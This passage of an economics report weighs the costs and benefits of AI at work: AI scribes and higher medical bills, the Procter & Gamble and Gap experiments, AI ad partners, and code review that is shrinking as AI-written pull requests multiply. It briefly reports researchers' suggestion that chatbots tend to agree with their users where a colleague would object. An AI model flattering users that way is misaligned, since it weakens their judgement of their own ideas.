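Hospitals can also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, but the doctor must check each draft, and reading one that can't be used wastes time. If reading a draft takes 20 seconds and writing a reply takes 60, drafts save time only if the doctor can send more than a third of them unchanged. The threshold is lower if correcting a weak draft is faster than writing a new reply.

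### Fuller notes and larger bills

American insurers pay more for a visit when the note documents a more complicated problem, and busy doctors often leave out details that would justify the higher payment. AI scribes include more of them. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a Texas cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. Holmgren and colleagues put the gain at UCSF at $3,044 a year per doctor, partly from the extra visits, with no rise in refused claims. One health system took in $1,004 more per clinician each month, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), which covers an October 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. That would more than pay for even a $600 subscription.

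A hospital that replaces human scribes with AI ones may gain less, because the human scribes' notes may already be full. In Dutta's study, doctors billed about the same amount of work per hour whether they had an AI scribe, a human scribe or no scribe.

Hospitals and insurers disagree about what the higher bills mean. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an aging population. The Wisconsin trial gives hospitals some support, because professional coders found that billed diagnoses matched the notes better when AI had written them (6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for human notes). But a Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis found that one anemia diagnosis in new mothers rose from 4 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions at some hospitals between 2022 and 2025, while blood transfusions barely changed (Fortune (2026)). At the hospital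 system with the steepest rise, fewer than a fifth of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The analysis concerns hospital billing in general, and AI scribes are only one possible cause of the increase.

When an AI scribe leads to a higher bill for the same care, the extra money is a transfer from whoever pays for insurance to the hospital. The transfer is revenue for the hospital, but it adds nothing to society's total cost except the expense of disputing the bills. A hospital can therefore report that its AI scribe pays for itself when patients, employers and taxpayers are paying for it.

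Insurers have started to push back. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying for many high-level visits at one level lower unless the notes clearly supported the claim. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to also cut their basic rates. Practices that adopted AI late or never would then earn less for the same visit.

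## One office worker with AI compared with a pair

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note has to catch its errors, because a patient's treatment may depend on the note. Most mistakes in office work, such as a weak product idea or a clumsy advertisement, do little harm, and someone can usually fix them the next day. If AI can replace a colleague in any kind of work, it should be able to do so in office work.

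### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

At the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, early product ideas usually come from small teams that combine research and development staff with commercial staff. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this arrangement with 791 employees, run between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, the employees worked on real problems from their own business units, such as the need for a new product, package or way of selling in shops. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with someone from the other group, with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with the chatbot first had an hour of training. Expert judges scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

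The table compares each arrangement with one person working without AI. Quality is in standard deviations, and 0.24 is an improvement of about 6 percent. The times come from an earlier version of the study.

| | Quality | Chance of a top-tenth proposal | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Pair | +0.24 | 9.5% | About the same |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | 16.4% less |
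| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | 12.7% less |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it and used 42 percent as much paid time. When people had AI, adding a human partner improved average quality by almost nothing. Even without AI, adding a partner doubled total pay for a 6 percent improvement in quality.

AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Among employees working alone without AI, research staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. The benefit was clearest for employees who rarely worked on new products. AI raised their solo scores by 0.32, while pairing two of them without AI raised scores by only 0.02.

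Pairs with AI had the best chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, at 15.0 percent, which may matter more to a company than average quality. But one person with AI had a 7.7 percent chance, so two people working separately with AI would produce at least one such proposal 14.8 percent of the time. The pairs' advantage may therefore come mostly from having two people at work rather than from their collaboration.

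The second person could be worth keeping. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that a workshop for about 800 professionals costs more than a million dollars, or about $1,250 a person. A second person raises the chance of a top-tenth proposal by about 7 percentage points, so each additional top-tenth proposal costs about $17,000. A successful product can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company would break even if only a tiny fraction of those proposals succeeded.

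Pairs without AI were better at recognizing their best idea. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for individuals and pairs with AI and 20 percent for a random pick. The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to agree with its user, whereas a colleague objects. Those with AI still ended up with better ideas because their initial five were better.

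The judges scored written proposals, and nobody knows how many would have become successful products. The partners were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about colleagues who have learned to rely on each other. Four of the authors work for Procter & Gamble, which also gave money to the Harvard institute that took part.

Pairs can also do worse with AI. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) summarizes a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Some pairs talked a problem through and then had Microsoft's Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to finish a document, and the documents they did finish scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale. Differences in session times and dropout rates make the cause uncertain.

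### Advertisements made with a person or with an AI

Ju and Aral (2026) studied a more routine task in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024, 2,234 Americans recruited online had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly gave 1,258 of them an AI partner and paired the other 976 with each other. Partners chatted and worked on a shared screen, where they could edit the text and choose or generate images. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had, but 94.5 percent of those with an AI guessed correctly.

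The participants made 11,024 ads. A human pair made 7.6 on average, about a third more than the 5.8 made by a person with AI. But each member of a pair averaged 3.8, so people with AI made 50 percent more ads each. Each participant earned $9, so pay came to $1.56 per ad with AI and $2.36 with a human partner.

The experiment had no group of people working alone without AI, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the AI. Two strangers who have to agree on every headline may slow each other down. If a person alone would also have made 5.8 ads without AI, the AI did not speed up the work.

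On a seven-point scale, separate raters scored the AI teams' ad text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral suggest that two people can discuss a picture until both find it appealing, while the AI was a poor judge of images. This experiment and the one at Procter & Gamble took place in 2024, and newer models may have closed the gap.

The AI teams' ads were also more alike, especially when people left more of the writing to the AI. An advertiser who wants to test many different ideas therefore gets fewer of them. The proposals written with AI at Procter & Gamble were more alike too.

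Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad did about equally well on cost per click, the share of views that led to a click, and the time people spent reading the report. Better text attracted more clicks, about 3.5 percent more for each point on the raters' scale. The AI teams' text was a third of a point better, which corresponds to about 1 percent more clicks.

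In the field test, showing each ad cost about $29, at an average of $7.53 per click, while using AI saved 80 cents in pay on making it. If AI ads cost 3 percent more per click, that saving would be gone. The test was too small to rule this out, since its results are consistent with AI ads costing anywhere from 4 percent less to 7 percent more per click. An advertiser that spends heavily on showing each ad should care much more about how well the ad works than about whether a person or AI helped make it.

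### Two programmers on one task

In both experiments, outside judges assessed the finished work. In an ordinary office, someone on the staff has to check it. Software companies have long paid for such checking, for example through pair programming, in which two developers work on the same code together, usually with one typing while the other watches and comments.

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) pooled experiments that compared pairs with developers working alone. Pairs finished sooner and their work was slightly better, but they used more paid hours in total. A pair saves pay only if it is more than twice as fast as one developer. If a task takes one developer ten hours and a pair seven, the pair uses 14 paid hours, and the extra four are worth paying for only if they prevent mistakes that would take more than four hours to fix later. Hannay and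 colleagues also found signs that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published, so the true benefits may be smaller.

Many companies use a cheaper cross-check called code review. One developer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. The colleague spends minutes or an hour on the task instead of working on it throughout. Reviewers have to keep up with writers for this to work, and AI has made writing code much faster.

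### Code that nobody reads

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but people read a smaller share of the code.

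| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. Given that growth and the shares in the table, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

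The company kept up mainly by routing work around its human reviewers. AI reviewers took on more of the reviewing as volume grew, and late in the period the company began to let AI review and automatic approval replace a colleague's review for some changes. About half of all pull requests continued to get a colleague's approval without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview and survey study, suggests that rising volume commonly pushes developers to use AI for reviewing. In that study, 89 percent of developers checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid, so part of the reviewer's job had become checking the AI's review.

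By the end, AI was also writing about 90 percent of the pull requests. An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and would then catch fewer errors than a human reviewer.

In the company's records so far, developers have not undone a larger share of changes, and they have been no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

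The same imbalance appeared when Sankaran and Banerjee asked three teams of four researchers to write a paper with AI in a 100-minute session. The teams produced material faster than they could judge it. One team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, the step where an undetected mistake would do the most harm. The pilot was small, and the deadline alone might explain some of the difficulty.

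### More code, few more products

Faster writing helps a company only if the later stages keep up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180 percent more changes to their code, submitted 150 percent more pull requests and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases, which are finished versions that people can install.

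Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model close in spirit to Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the weakest step limits the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human work that follows. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means hardly at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

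Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, X is code, H is human work such as reviewing and releasing, and the exponents follow from the 0.25. All three start at 1. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. To get further, the company has to add human work or let machines take over the later stages too.

Customer demand may be another limit. The number of new apps rose in three of four major online marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these marketplaces. Some of the new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

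These findings allow a rough break-even calculation for the company in He and colleagues' study. Its AI bill in April 2026 was $856 per developer. Suppose a developer costs $15,000 for a 160-hour month and a careful review takes an hour (both figures are invented). For people to comment on 39 percent of pull requests again, they would have to write eight more careful reviews per developer per month, which would cost $750. The AI bill and the added reviews would together cost about $1,600 per developer per month.

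The main estimate from He and colleagues is that a developer's own use of AI raised the number of pull requests by 46 percent. That increase would be worth $6,900 a month if each extra pull request were worth as much as an old one, so the company breaks even if each is worth 23 percent as much. On GitHub, a 150 percent increase in pull requests came with a 30 percent increase in releases. If releases are a fair measure of value, an extra pull request was worth about 20 percent of an old one, just below the break-even point. The real result could be considerably better or worse, because a release may now contain more than it used to and public projects on GitHub differ from this company's products.

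### Skill, juniors and late errors

None of these studies measured how people's skills changed over several years. The Procter & Gamble workshop lasted a day and the advertising task 40 minutes. The software study covered 28 months, but it counted pull requests and did not test what developers knew.

Going by the Procter & Gamble results, inexperienced employees who worked alone with AI instead of beside an expert would write proposals that were about as good, at least on the day, but they would not hear the expert explain why an idea had failed before. In software, Scientific American reports concerns that junior developers who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand and finish the code they generate, and that engineers sometimes have to help colleagues complete such work. The time those engineers lose belongs in B, the burden on whoever remains, but counting only the junior's output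 would miss it.

Training beside an expert can be worth more than it costs, though not necessarily to the employer that provides it. Suppose an expert who costs $150,000 a year spends one day a week with a junior for three years, which takes $90,000 of the expert's time. If the training then makes the junior's work worth $50,000 more a year, the company recovers the cost in less than two years. If the junior leaves first, the next employer gets the benefit, so companies are tempted to leave training to others, like airlines that could hire captains trained elsewhere.

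Errors that surface late are just as hard to see in these studies. Suppose a company like the one above used to merge 1,000 changes a month and now merges 3,100, and the number merged without human review rises from 110 to about 990. If one in 200 of these contains a fault that costs $20,000 when it surfaces a year later, the faults from each month's work cost about $100,000. Having someone spend 20 minutes reading each unreviewed change would cost about $31,000 at the pay assumed earlier, so it would be worth paying for if it caught at least 31 percent of the faults. The company could not know whether it would, because its records cover only changes that someone undid or fixed soon afterward.
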